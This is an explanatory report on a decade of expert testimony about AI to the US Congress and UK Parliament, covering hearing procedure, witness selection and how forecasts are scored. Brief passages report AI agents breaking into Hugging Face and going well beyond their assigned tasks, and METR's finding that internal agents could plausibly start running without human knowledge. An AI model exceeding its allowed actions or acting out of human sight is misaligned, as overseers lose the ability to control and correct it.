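# What a decade of expert testimony to legislatures on AI got right and wrong

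## How testimony works and how its accuracy can be checked

Legislators write laws on subjects that few of them have worked in, so they use committees to learn about them. A committee invites experts, takes their statements, questions them in public and publishes what they said. Since 2016, committees of the US Congress and the UK Parliament have held many such hearings on artificial intelligence (AI). Witnesses have included company founders, academics, civil rights advocates and people who left AI laboratories over safety. They told lawmakers how fast the technology would advance, what harm it might do and what the law should require. Many of the dates they gave or implied had passed by December 2026, so readers can now check much of the testimony against what happened.

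Judging the accuracy of testimony fairly requires some knowledge of procedure. Procedure affects how carefully witnesses word their claims, which version of their words is preserved, and whether anyone has to respond to a proposal.

### A hearing in Congress

At a congressional hearing, invited witnesses give statements to a committee and answer members' questions. Carr (2006), in *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, described hearings as the main formal way for committees to gather information while a policy is still taking shape. Some hearings concern a particular bill, and others explore an issue before the committee has a bill. Ban, Park and You, in *Hearings on the Hill*, separate the two because members want analysis while the policy is open and, once there is a bill, a sense of who supports it.

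Testimony starts with an invitation, which a witness can decline. In September 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, declined a Senate subcommittee's invitation to discuss attacks by AI agents, according to the subcommittee's chairman, quoted in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, notes in its guide to the rule that lets the minority party call its own witnesses that a House committee can respond to a refusal with a subpoena, a legal order to appear.

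Witnesses then file written testimony. Most Senate committees must receive it at least a day before the hearing, and they seldom limit its length, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). They do limit speaking time, so witnesses usually read a shortened version aloud. House witnesses from outside government must also disclose federal grants and contracts from the current and previous two fiscal years. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015) explains that this rule is meant to help members weigh a witness's views. As described there, the rule covers only federal money, not a witness's shares in an AI company.

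Members then question the witnesses, and staff often draft the questions. In the House, every member of the committee may question each witness for five minutes, and several Senate committees have similar limits. Witnesses seldom testify under oath unless the hearing is an investigation or a confirmation. Senators often send more written questions afterwards. The replies may appear at the back of the published volume and are worth reading because a witness who has had time to think may qualify what he or she said at the hearing.

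House transcripts must be verbatim or nearly so, and speakers may correct only grammatical, typographical and technical errors. Senate committees must post a transcript or recording of a public session within 21 business days. The formal process can end there, because US committees are not required to issue a report after a hearing, and no general rule requires the administration to respond to a witness's proposals.

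### An inquiry in Westminster

In the UK, a hearing, which Parliament calls oral evidence, is one stage of a select committee's inquiry. Select committees are made up of members from several parties, and those that scrutinise a government department have up to 11 members, according to the UK Parliament's *Select Committees*. Under the House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022), the committee usually starts by publishing a call for evidence. Anyone may send a submission, and the committee often picks its witnesses from those who did. It can compel witnesses to attend but rarely does.

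A British committee session usually lasts up to two hours, and members prefer to begin with questions, without slides and normally without an opening statement. The transcript therefore consists largely of answers to members' questions, whereas an American one begins with the witness's own statement. Knowingly misleading the committee is a contempt of the House. Nobody can use formal evidence as the basis of a lawsuit or prosecution against the witness, which gives some protection to a former employee who criticises a company. A witness who wants to correct the transcript sends a separate note, which the committee publishes beside the original.

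The committee then usually publishes a report with recommendations, and the government should reply within two months. Lords committees work in much the same way, except that their special inquiries finish within a year. Calling a submission "evidence" here doesn't mean that anyone has checked its quality. Geddes (2023), who studied how select committees gather and use evidence, found that his interviewees generally used the word for almost anything formally submitted.

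The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went through most of these stages in eight weeks in autumn 2026. On 22 September it published *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), with a list of possible questions, including whether the law should require safety testing before release. On 13 October it opened *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) with three panels in one afternoon, the first of researchers and former laboratory employees, the second of company representatives and the third of officials. Members immediately asked the second panel about the first panel's evidence. The committee explained in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that it would issue several narrow calls for written evidence over time, whereas most inquiries begin with a single broad one.

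Its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out on 18 November, and the government has two months, until 18 January 2027, to reply. The footnotes cite oral evidence by question number, such as "Q6–7". Commons transcripts number every question, and the numbering can continue from one session to the next, as in the transcript of the Procedure Committee's *Correcting the record* (2022), which starts at question 25. A reader can therefore trace a committee's conclusion to the exact answer behind it in a minute or two, which is rarely possible with a US hearing.

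### The main hearings, 2016 to 2026

The first congressional entry below is the hearing that the Senate Commerce Committee announced in *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016). Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired it, believed it was the first congressional hearing on AI, according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”*. The list is a selection because AI hearings later became so common that the law firm Akin Gump, in *AI Hearings* (2025), counted four in one week of September 2025. It leaves out informal meetings, such as the House Oversight roundtable that Newsday covered in April 2026.

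- March 2016 to May 2017: Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*
- 30 November 2016: Senate Commerce subcommittee, the state of AI and its effects on commerce
- 2017 to 2018: Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, economic, ethical and social effects of AI
- 22 May 2019: House Oversight Committee, facial recognition and civil rights
- 13 June 2019: House Intelligence Committee, deepfakes and other manipulated media
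- September 2020: Lords Liaison Committee, follow-up to the 2017–18 Lords inquiry, from Parallel Parliament's *Select Committee Inquiries*
- 2023: Lords special inquiry committee, AI in weapons systems, which the UK Parliament dates to the 2022–23 session
- 16 May 2023: Senate Judiciary subcommittee, rules for AI
- September 2023: Senate Judiciary Committee, how to govern AI
- 5 June 2025: House Oversight Committee, *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*
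- 17 September 2025: House Oversight subcommittee, *Shaping Tomorrow*, on the future of AI
- 17 December 2025: House Energy and Commerce subcommittee, AI and biosecurity
- 14 January 2026: House Science Committee, the US AI Action Plan
- 3 March 2026: Senate Commerce subcommittee, AI for safety, productivity and care, from Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat*
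- 14 September 2026 (date of report): Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*
- 30 September 2026: Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, *Rogue AI*, on attacks by AI agents
- 13 October 2026: Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, AI safety and governance
- 1 December 2026: House Science subcommittee, *Innovation at Work*, on AI in American life and in research
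- 2 December 2026: two House Oversight subcommittees, *Defend, Detect, Disclose*, on cyber incidents involving AI

### What kind of claim, and about what kind of AI

A forecast is a claim that something will or may happen, and a reader can check it if it names an event and a date. A warning is a forecast of harm, often conditional on nobody acting to prevent it. A recommendation is a witness's proposal for what the legislature or government should do.

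A five-minute statement can contain a forecast, a warning and a recommendation. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI forecaster, put the chance that AI would take over the whole AI research process by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He feared that people might then notice AI systems pursuing their own goals only when it was too late, and he asked the government to intervene to slow the work. Later events can confirm or refute the forecast and the warning, while the question for the recommendation is whether anyone followed it.

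Several terms for AI recur. Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as recognising faces. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, was describing narrow AI in 2016 when he told senators, in CRA's account, that AI programs were at best "idiot savants". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people across most tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the frontier models of 2023 are not frontier models now.

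Forecasts of AGI are the hardest to check. OpenAI defines AGI as a system that does most economically valuable work better than people. Checking a forecast against that definition requires evidence about jobs and output, but test results might be enough to meet a broader definition, so two witnesses who name the same year may be forecasting different events.

### From a quotation to a verdict

Suppose a witness told a House committee in March 2019, "Within five years, if the courts allow it, software will do most of the interpreting in American courtrooms." The example is invented, but predictions in testimony typically take this form.

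1. Find the exact words, in the transcript and in the written testimony. The two may differ, and a newspaper may have dropped "if the courts allow it".
2. Fix the event. "Most of the interpreting" could mean more than half the hours or more than half the cases, and the checker has to choose a reading before looking at the result.
3. Fix the date. Five years from the hearing is March 2024.
4. Note any condition. Here it is permission from the courts.
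5. Find the outcome, preferably in a source with no stake in the witness's reputation.
6. Give one of four verdicts: held up, failed, too early to say, or too vague to check.

If the courts had given permission and human interpreters still did most of the work in March 2024, the forecast was wrong. If the courts had refused, the forecast had not been tested, and "too early to say" is the closest of the four verdicts, provided the checker adds the reason. A statement that makes two claims gets a separate verdict for each.

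Scoring forecasts before their deadlines favors witnesses who expected rapid change. A forecast that something will happen by 2030 can be proved right as soon as it happens, but it can't be proved wrong before 2030. The reverse is true of a forecast that something will *not* happen by 2030. A tally taken in December 2026 can therefore count unexpired forecasts of rapid change as correct but not as wrong. The fairest comparison uses forecasts whose deadlines have passed.

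### Scoring a probability

Some witnesses give a probability, which can be scored more finely than as right or wrong. The usual measure is the squared error, which forecasters call the Brier score, and lower scores are better. It is calculated as (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the probability as a fraction and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

A hypothetical witness who gives an event a 70% chance of happening within three years scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a witness must score below 0.25 to do better.

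Witnesses get the best average score on this measure by stating the chance they actually believe. If the true chance is *q*, a witness who says *p* has an average score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term is due to luck, which no forecaster can remove, and the first is zero only when the witness states the true chance. If the true chance is 70%, a witness who says 70% averages 0.21. A witness who says 90% leans the right way but averages 0.25, the same as someone who always says 50%.

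A single score shows little, since a good forecaster will often score 0.49. Kokotajlo's 50% forecast will score 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The forecast is still informative, because a colleague who gave the same event a 5% chance by 2028 would score far worse if it happened and far better if it did not. But most witnesses give no probabilities, so this report has to judge most of the record using the four verdicts.

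### Three ways to misjudge a witness

A warning that people heeded can look false. If a witness predicts harm and the legislature acts to prevent it, a comparison of the prediction with events will count it as wrong. But any witness whose predicted harm didn't occur can claim that the warning prevented it. That claim deserves credit only if somebody took a specific step before the harm was due and that step could plausibly have prevented it. It also helps to look at places where nobody acted, because if the harm didn't occur there either, the warning was probably wrong.

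Vagueness also protects a witness. "AI could pose serious risks to society" specifies no event, size or date, and "could" is consistent with any outcome. Such a claim can't be proved right or wrong, so a witness should get no credit for it when something bad eventually happens. Ban and colleagues' measure of testimony counts statements as analytical information only if they are about the policy under discussion and falsifiable, meaning that evidence could show them to be wrong. Judging a claim too vague to check doesn't mean the witness was wrong. A witness may hedge because the answer is uncertain, and a careful witness may make fewer checkable claims than a reckless one.

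Hindsight biases which claims people choose to check, before they judge any of them. The best-known quotations are those that later events made look prophetic or foolish, so we can learn little from them about the witnesses as a group. At the 2016 Senate hearing, Cruz brought up Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, and people tend to remember moments like that. But CRA reported that the committee repeatedly heard advice to spend more federal money on basic research. A sound check covers every checkable claim in a statement, including the dull ones.

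Hindsight can also make an assessment of the present look like a failed forecast. Ban and colleagues describe a hearing on 3 March 2020 at which Senator Lamar Alexander said he believed most people in the United States "are at low risk" from the coronavirus. He used the present tense and named no later date, so his assessment should be judged by whether it was reasonable given what people knew that day.

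### Did the testimony change the law?

Recommendations need a separate test, which is whether they influenced the law. The witness must have made the proposal before the law was drafted. The law must contain a matching provision, preferably a specific one, since a shared duty to report incidents within a stated number of days is better evidence than a shared concern for safety. There must also be a documented link, such as a committee report or a sponsor's statement that credits the testimony. Without that link, a match doesn't show influence, because witnesses often repeat ideas already circulating among staff, campaigners and companies, and the law's drafters may have drawn on the same source.

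Under the first part, witnesses at a hearing on an existing bill cannot be the origin of its text, though they may prompt amendments. The third part is easier to meet in the UK, where a report's footnotes lead to the testimony and the government's reply shows what ministers accepted. In Congress, it usually depends on a member saying that the testimony was used. In a passage quoted by Ban and colleagues, Senator Richard Blumenthal told witnesses at a Senate Judiciary hearing in September 2023 that he could go through his proposed framework for AI legislation and tie its proposals to "specific comments made by Sam Altman or others who have testified before". His statement documents a link from testimony to a framework, not to a statute. Sponsors also have a motive to credit famous experts, whose names help win support for a bill. Even a documented link therefore shows only that lawmakers used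 the testimony, not whether they would have written the same text without it.

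## Who is invited to testify

Anyone checking testimony can judge only what witnesses said in public, and committees choose the witnesses. In Congress, members and their staff suggest names, but the chair makes the final decision. Since 1970, chamber rules have let the minority party call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2022) notes that committees assemble some panels to represent several points of view and others only one.

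### Witnesses in Congress, 1960 to 2018

Their study covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings. They took the names and affiliations from ProQuest Congressional, a commercial database, and sorted the affiliations into 18 types. To do this, they compiled more than a million organisation names from lobbying disclosures, donor records, a Washington directory and official lists. They assigned each one a type, then matched the list to the witnesses, partly with software and partly by hand. About 3% of witnesses had no recorded affiliation.

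Ban and colleagues report that federal officials were the largest type, at 25% of witnesses. State and local governments supplied 10.6%, Congress 9.8%, membership associations such as veterans' groups 9.4%, corporations 8.9%, think tanks and universities 8.5%, nonprofits 7.5% and trade associations 6.5%. The other ten types each made up less than 3%: private citizens, labor unions, health care, agriculture, lawyers and lobbyists, Native American groups, schools, courts, religious bodies and international organisations.

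The researchers counted words associated with analysis in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016 to see whether these types of witness gave different kinds of evidence. Federal officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and private citizens and religious witnesses used the lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was small, about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923, and a count of analytical words can't show whether the analysis was right.

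The mix of witnesses depends partly on whether the committee already has a bill. House committees invite relatively more federal officials, researchers and company representatives when they don't have one. When they do, they invite more witnesses from a wider range of groups, and a larger share come from unions, trade associations and membership groups.

The study measures a panel's range as 1 − Σ*s*², where *s* is each type's share of the panel. Four witnesses of four different types score 1 − 4 × (¼)² = 0.75, and four from corporations score 0. The measure can overstate how much the witnesses' interests differ. The House Homeland Security Committee's notice for a 4 June 2026 hearing, *The AI Security Landscape*, lists witnesses from Google, the Frontier Model Forum, the start-up Corridor Security and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. If Google and Corridor Security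 count as corporations and the Forum as a trade association, the panel scores 0.625. But the Forum represents leading AI developers, including Google, so two of the four witnesses spoke for overlapping interests.

Party control also affects invitations. When the president's party doesn't control the House, the share of witnesses who are federal officials falls by 2.6 percentage points, and the share who are researchers rises by 2 points, to about a fifth above its usual level. The fall in officials occurs mainly on issues that the president stresses in State of the Union addresses. Ban and colleagues infer that the majority is limiting the influence of a rival administration. Party makes less difference to the questions members ask. In *C-QUERI*, Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025) built a dataset from the transcripts of 16,130 hearings and trained software to guess a member's party from the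 member's questions. The software was right 59% of the time, while always guessing the more common party would be right about 51% of the time.

In 1995 the new Republican majority in the House abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised committees on science since the 1970s. The House Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, both of which have since held hearings on AI, had relied on it heavily. Ban and colleagues compared the change in these two committees' witness lists with the change in committees that had hardly used the office, which removes any trend common to both groups. The share of researchers on the two committees' panels fell by at least 24% relative to the others. The study suggests that the two committees couldn't make up for the loss by calling more outside scientists, because the same reform cut the committee staff who find and prepare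 witnesses. With only two committees in the affected group, some other change peculiar to them could account for part of the drop.

### Who spoke about AI

Those data stop in 2018, before most AI hearings. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six AI hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them into themes and looked for assumptions that witnesses and senators shared.

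Leach argues that company witnesses promoted three ideas and senators adopted them: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American AI companies advance American values. Leach says these ideas made strict regulation look futile or un-American and drew attention away from present harms. The best evidence is how a claim about cancer changed between the first two hearings. At the first, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer but that current systems couldn't. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat.

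Leach coded the study's passages alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have found the same themes, and the paper gives representative quotations instead of counts. Leach was also looking for framings that served the industry, which made them easier to find. The hearings all came from one subcommittee under one party's control, and the transcripts can't show where senators got their ideas. Some of the evidence points away from industry influence. The largest estimate of AI's value, $14 quadrillion, came from an academic, Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Blumenthal dismissed a pause in AI development at a hearing where two of the three witnesses, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, had signed an open letter calling for one.

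The technology industry's share of the panels depends on who is counted. Leach counts ten of sixteen participants in the text, but the paper's appendix lists 21. By the appendix's labels, eight of the 21 (38%) belonged only to the technology industry. Adding three people with ties to both industry and research makes 11 (52%), and adding a former OpenAI employee and a former member of OpenAI's board makes 13 (62%). Three more witnesses represented media companies, which had their own financial interest in whether AI developers must pay for news.

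Even the lowest figure is far above the 9% of all congressional witnesses who came from corporations. Academics were also much more common than usual, at about a third. None of the 21 witnesses was a federal official, compared with a quarter of witnesses in the long-run data. Some of that gap is to be expected, because the long-run figure includes hearings held to question agencies. No federal agency was in charge of AI in 2023, which may also have contributed. Senators learned about the technology mainly from people who built or studied it, and hardly at all from people who would have to enforce a law on it.

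The panels at other hearings varied a great deal.

| Hearing | Where the witnesses worked | From AI developers or their suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2016, state of AI | Microsoft, OpenAI, Carnegie Mellon, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, MD Anderson Cancer Center | 2 of 5 |
| 22 May 2019, facial recognition | Algorithmic Justice League, American Civil Liberties Union, two law schools; one former police chief | 0 of 5 |
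| 13 June 2019, deepfakes | OpenAI, two universities, Foreign Policy Research Institute | 1 of 4 |
| 16 May 2023, rules for AI | OpenAI, IBM, New York University | 2 of 3 |
| 8 May 2025, Senate Commerce Committee | OpenAI, AMD, CoreWeave, Microsoft | 4 of 4 |
| 30 September 2026, AI agents | METR, Apollo Research, AI Futures Project, Georgetown University, Dragos | 0 of 5 |

The U.S. Senate record of the May 2025 hearing lists a chief executive or president from each of four companies, including a chipmaker (AMD) and a firm that rents out computing power (CoreWeave). Sixteen months later, Liu reported, another Senate committee heard from two organisations that test AI models, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, a law professor and an industrial security firm. The difference isn't evidence of a trend, because a hearing's subject and chair both affect who is invited. A hearing on civil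 rights will draw civil rights lawyers in any year, and Google was still on a House panel in June 2026.

A witness's employer can also keep the same name while its interests change. OpenAI sent a witness to four of these six hearings. It was a young nonprofit in 2016, and by 2023 it was selling ChatGPT subscriptions with Microsoft's backing. Altman told senators in May 2023 that he had no equity in the company, and later said he had a small indirect stake through an investment fund.

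Witnesses from outside the AI companies have interests too. In September 2026 Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, which sells cybersecurity to industrial operators, told senators that many utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recommended independent evaluation of AI models, which is Apollo's own work. Both may well be right, but readers should know about these interests.

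### Do company witnesses distort the record?

An executive can mislead a committee without saying anything false, by choosing which risks and remedies to talk about. In May 2023 Altman agreed with nearly every concern that senators raised. Olson's *Can Senate trust OpenAI chief's pledge to work on guardrails?* warned that his duty was still to his company's success. Gizmodo's *Congress gives Sam Altman a big kiss* raised the more specific suspicion that warnings about AI can serve an established company by leading to rules that make it too expensive for competitors to enter the market.

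Critics can attribute anything an executive says to financial interest. They can explain support for regulation as an attempt to shut out rivals, and opposition as an attempt to protect profits. So a financial interest is a good reason to check a claim, but we can't use it to tell which claims are wrong.

Defenders of company testimony can reply that only the companies know what unreleased systems can do. Developers test and use their models internally before releasing them, so a panel without developers may be describing older systems. Former employees can fill some of the gap, but their knowledge becomes dated after they leave.

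This reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now. For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and saw private information on how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified in September 2026, so senators did hear from someone outside the companies who had inside knowledge of them.

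But that access depends on the companies' consent. They approved which non-public evidence METR could publish, although METR says the companies had no editorial control over the report. A company can also become less open. In a letter to Altman on 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its agents' failures and that its newest model was harder to audit.

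Executives' special knowledge makes them valuable witnesses on what their systems can do and how their companies use them, but it gives them no special authority on who should pay for the damage or whether the government should license models. The Commons committee handled this sensibly by holding back-to-back panels in October 2026.

### What lawmakers heard in private

Much of what experts have told lawmakers about AI never entered a hearing record. Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums". Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg attended the first, along with union and civil rights leaders. Schumer's office released written statements from many participants, but the public has no transcript of the discussion. Senator Josh Hawley skipped the first forum because he objected to the format. The day before it, he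 and Blumenthal had questioned Microsoft's president in an open hearing, and those answers are on the public record.

A later private session had a very different guest list. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported plans for an hour-long bipartisan meeting on 16 September. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the schedule. Privacy may encourage speakers on any side to be frank, but it also means nobody can hold them to their forecasts.

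Altman, too, spoke to senators privately that summer. On 29 July, he said he was meeting senators about OpenAI's upcoming models (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*). He and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia were due to see Senator Mark Warner that week (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*). Two months later, Altman declined Hawley's invitation to testify in public.

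Altman also missed a hearing in Australia that week. *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that neither he nor Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would attend the inquiry's session in Canberra on 1 October. OpenAI said the invitation had come too late, and a person familiar with the matter gave the same reason for Anthropic, which asked for another date. OpenAI arranged to send its chief strategy officer to a different parliamentary committee five days later. The inquiry's chair, Sarah Hanson-Young, objected that "this can't all be done behind closed doors".

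In Washington, OpenAI agreed to answer lawmakers' questions in writing, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman to Skip Congressional Hearing* (Jha, 2026). Hawley had already sent Altman 16 questions, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (Reuters, 2026) reported, and set a deadline of 1 October, the day after the hearing. Written answers can be more precise than spoken ones, but senators had to question the other witnesses without being sure they would have OpenAI's answers first, and they couldn't press Altman on anything those answers left out.

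## Forecasts of how fast AI would advance

Between 2016 and 2026, members of Congress and Parliament repeatedly asked witnesses when AI would match human intelligence. The answers ranged from about three years to "decades if at all", and people working on the same technology at the same time could differ by decades.

Most witnesses reasoned in one of two ways. Current and former employees of AI companies tended to measure a trend, usually the growth of computing power, and project it forward. Academics and officials tended to start from what machines couldn't yet do and judge how hard the missing science would be. Exceptions included Meta's chief AI scientist, who was a sceptic. Still, the forecast dates a committee heard depended partly on which witnesses it chose.

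### What AI could do by December 2026

By late 2026 a single general-purpose model could write software, work through problems in physics and mathematics at an expert level, translate, and discuss its answers in ordinary language. That autumn AI systems proved several mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades. Kokotajlo told senators in September that AI was writing almost all the code at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. He said about a thousand AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents went well beyond their assigned tasks.

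Progress was still fast. The research group Epoch AI keeps an index of model capabilities. Its *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the best models' scores have risen by 14 points a year since developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The index has no natural unit, so nobody can convert 14 points into a distance from human ability.

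People still set the goals. Kokotajlo compared staff at AI companies to managers of AI employees, and said the companies were only starting to train AI to do research from beginning to end. People still do most paid work across the economy.

That rules out AGI by OpenAI's economic definition, which co-founder Greg Brockman gave House members in June 2018 (House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) used a looser definition, AI that equals or beats people on most cognitive tasks. If a task is something one person can set and another can mark, such as an exam paper or a programming problem, there is a good case that the best models already qualify. The case is much weaker if a task means a job that lasts for months and has unclear goals.

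### 2016: no date, then a range of ninety years

On 24 May 2016, Nick Jennings, a member of the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, gave MPs one of the decade's earliest forecasts. He told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2016) that narrow AI was already in use, in Facebook's friend suggestions and voice recognition on phones. He said the general AI seen in movies was "an extremely long way away" because building it was an exceedingly difficult scientific and engineering problem. He expected machines to become steadily more general before then.

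The forecast is too vague to check because it gave no date. One MP might have taken it to mean 15 years and another 100. Even so, Jennings wanted the public involved at once, and he contrasted the early public debate on embryo research with the late one on genetically modified crops.

Six months later, on 30 November, Brockman told senators that general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away", according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness*. That range runs from 2026 to 2116, so wide that only its lower bound rules anything out. The lower bound was correct, because AGI by OpenAI's own definition had not arrived by 30 November 2026.

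Brockman was bolder in his written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, where he wrote that the field was moving from narrow systems to general ones that would handle many tasks and improvise when they ran into trouble. Andrew Moore's phrase at the same hearing, "idiot savants", was a fair description of AI in 2016. Brockman's account fairly describes AI in 2026, but he gave no date, so it deserves less credit than hindsight suggests. He also reminded senators that advanced AI had "seemed just around the corner for decades".

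### February 2018: could a machine pass for a person?

At the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee's *Game Changers* hearing on 14 February 2018, Representative Thomas Massie asked four witnesses how many years away AI was from passing the Turing test. In this test, a person holds a typed conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a human or a machine. Amir Khosrowshahi of Intel answered "Twenty-plus". Charles Isbell of Georgia Tech joked that it would happen the day after he died. Ian Buck of Nvidia said it was decades away and compared the question to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

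Oren Etzioni, who ran the nonprofit Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the Turing test a test of human gullibility and expected machines to pass it much sooner than his colleagues did. But he thought true human-level intelligence was 20 or 25 years away or more, which he called "effectively beyond the foreseeable future".

His forecast about the test came true in little more than five years. In July 2023 Bengio told senators that AI had reached Turing's milestone, since people found it hard to tell a machine from a human in a text chat. Khosrowshahi's answer was therefore wrong. Buck's probably was too, although he spoke after Etzioni had turned the discussion to human-level intelligence and may have been referring to that instead. A sceptic can still ask for a harder test. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Michael Cohen, a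 doctoral researcher at Oxford, pointed out that a machine might pass for an ordinary person before it could pass for an expert.

*Written Testimony of Oren Etzioni* (2018) explains why Etzioni expected human-level AI to take a long time. In the machine learning of the day, people chose the categories, such as cats and dogs, and labelled the examples by hand, leaving the algorithm only "the last mile of learning". AlphaGo, which had beaten a champion at the board game Go in 2016, couldn't play poker, cross a street or explain its moves. Etzioni said no machine had "even a modicum of common sense". He expected the next five or ten years to bring more and more systems of the same kind.

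This was an accurate description of 2018, and companies did go on to build many more narrow systems, but it failed as a guide to where the field was heading. Massie had also asked what breakthrough would deserve a prize, and Etzioni chose a system that could do many tasks without people retraining it by hand each time. He thought the field was very far from building one. Less than five years later, in November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which fits his description well.

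He wrongly assumed in his testimony that people would have to keep labelling the data. Four months later, Brockman told the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee about a neural network that had learned by reading 7,000 books, without anyone supplying the right answers. That network was the first of the GPT series, which led to ChatGPT. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later described the method to senators at a hearing (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Developers train the model to fill in blanks in a text, so the text itself contains the answers. Once that worked, developers could train on as much writing as they could collect.

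### June 2018: an extrapolator and a sceptic at the same table

At the June 2018 hearing, Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, told members that nobody was likely to fully achieve general AI for decades, if ever. Brockman, who also testified, argued that it might come sooner than most people expected. Representative Daniel Lipinski asked them why they disagreed.

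Brockman answered that OpenAI had found the training compute of the largest AI systems had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. Moore's law, under which chips double in power every 18 months to two years, would have given only a 12-fold increase over the same period. On whether AGI was near, he said only that "we can't rule it out". Persons replied that many people in the field were "mildly skeptical". He said imitating human intelligence was much easier to talk about than to do, especially when nobody had properly defined it.

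Brockman's figures are consistent with each other, though they cover a little over five years rather than the six he mentioned. A 300,000-fold increase is about 2^18.2, or just over 18 doublings, which take 64 months at three and a half months each. If chips double in power every 18 months, Moore's law gives an increase of 2^(64/18), or about 12-fold, over the same 64 months.

Ordinary improvement in chips accounts for a factor of 12 in the 300,000-fold increase in computing that OpenAI measured. The remaining factor of 25,000 had to come from using more chips, using chips designed for AI and running them for longer. Much of that costs money, and a company can't multiply its spending indefinitely. If a training run cost $1 million in 2018 and chips improved only as fast as Moore's law, five more years of growth at the rate OpenAI measured would have raised the cost to about $14 billion.

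Brockman nevertheless forecast that the growth would continue for another five years on proven hardware alone. Doubling every 3.5 months for five years gives 2^(60/3.5), or about 145,000-fold growth. His own illustration implied a further 125,000-fold. He imagined a phone battery that lasts a day, then 800 years after the growth up to 2018, then 100 million years after the growth to come.

Brockman's forecast for training compute failed. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. Five years at that rate gives about 3,100-fold growth, 1/46 of what Brockman expected. The comparison is rough because OpenAI counted the largest training runs of every kind, while Epoch's estimate covers only language models and starts 18 months after the hearing. Even so, Brockman would have been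 right only if compute had doubled every two months during those 18 months. At fivefold a year, the growth he expected by mid-2023 would have taken until late 2025.

General-purpose chatbots arrived anyway, on far less computing power than Brockman had projected. But he was right that more computing power could produce more general systems. His statement that nobody could rule AGI out is too vague to check. Still, he gave members a quantity to watch, whereas Persons's forecast of "decades" could not be checked for at least 20 years.

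### January 2023: the paper and the plaster

Eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that AI was still "very far from human-level intelligence". As an example, he said ChatGPT couldn't work out how to join two pieces of paper with only a pair of scissors and a sticking plaster, though almost any child would see that the plaster could hold the paper together. He said ChatGPT failed because this use of a plaster didn't appear in its training data.

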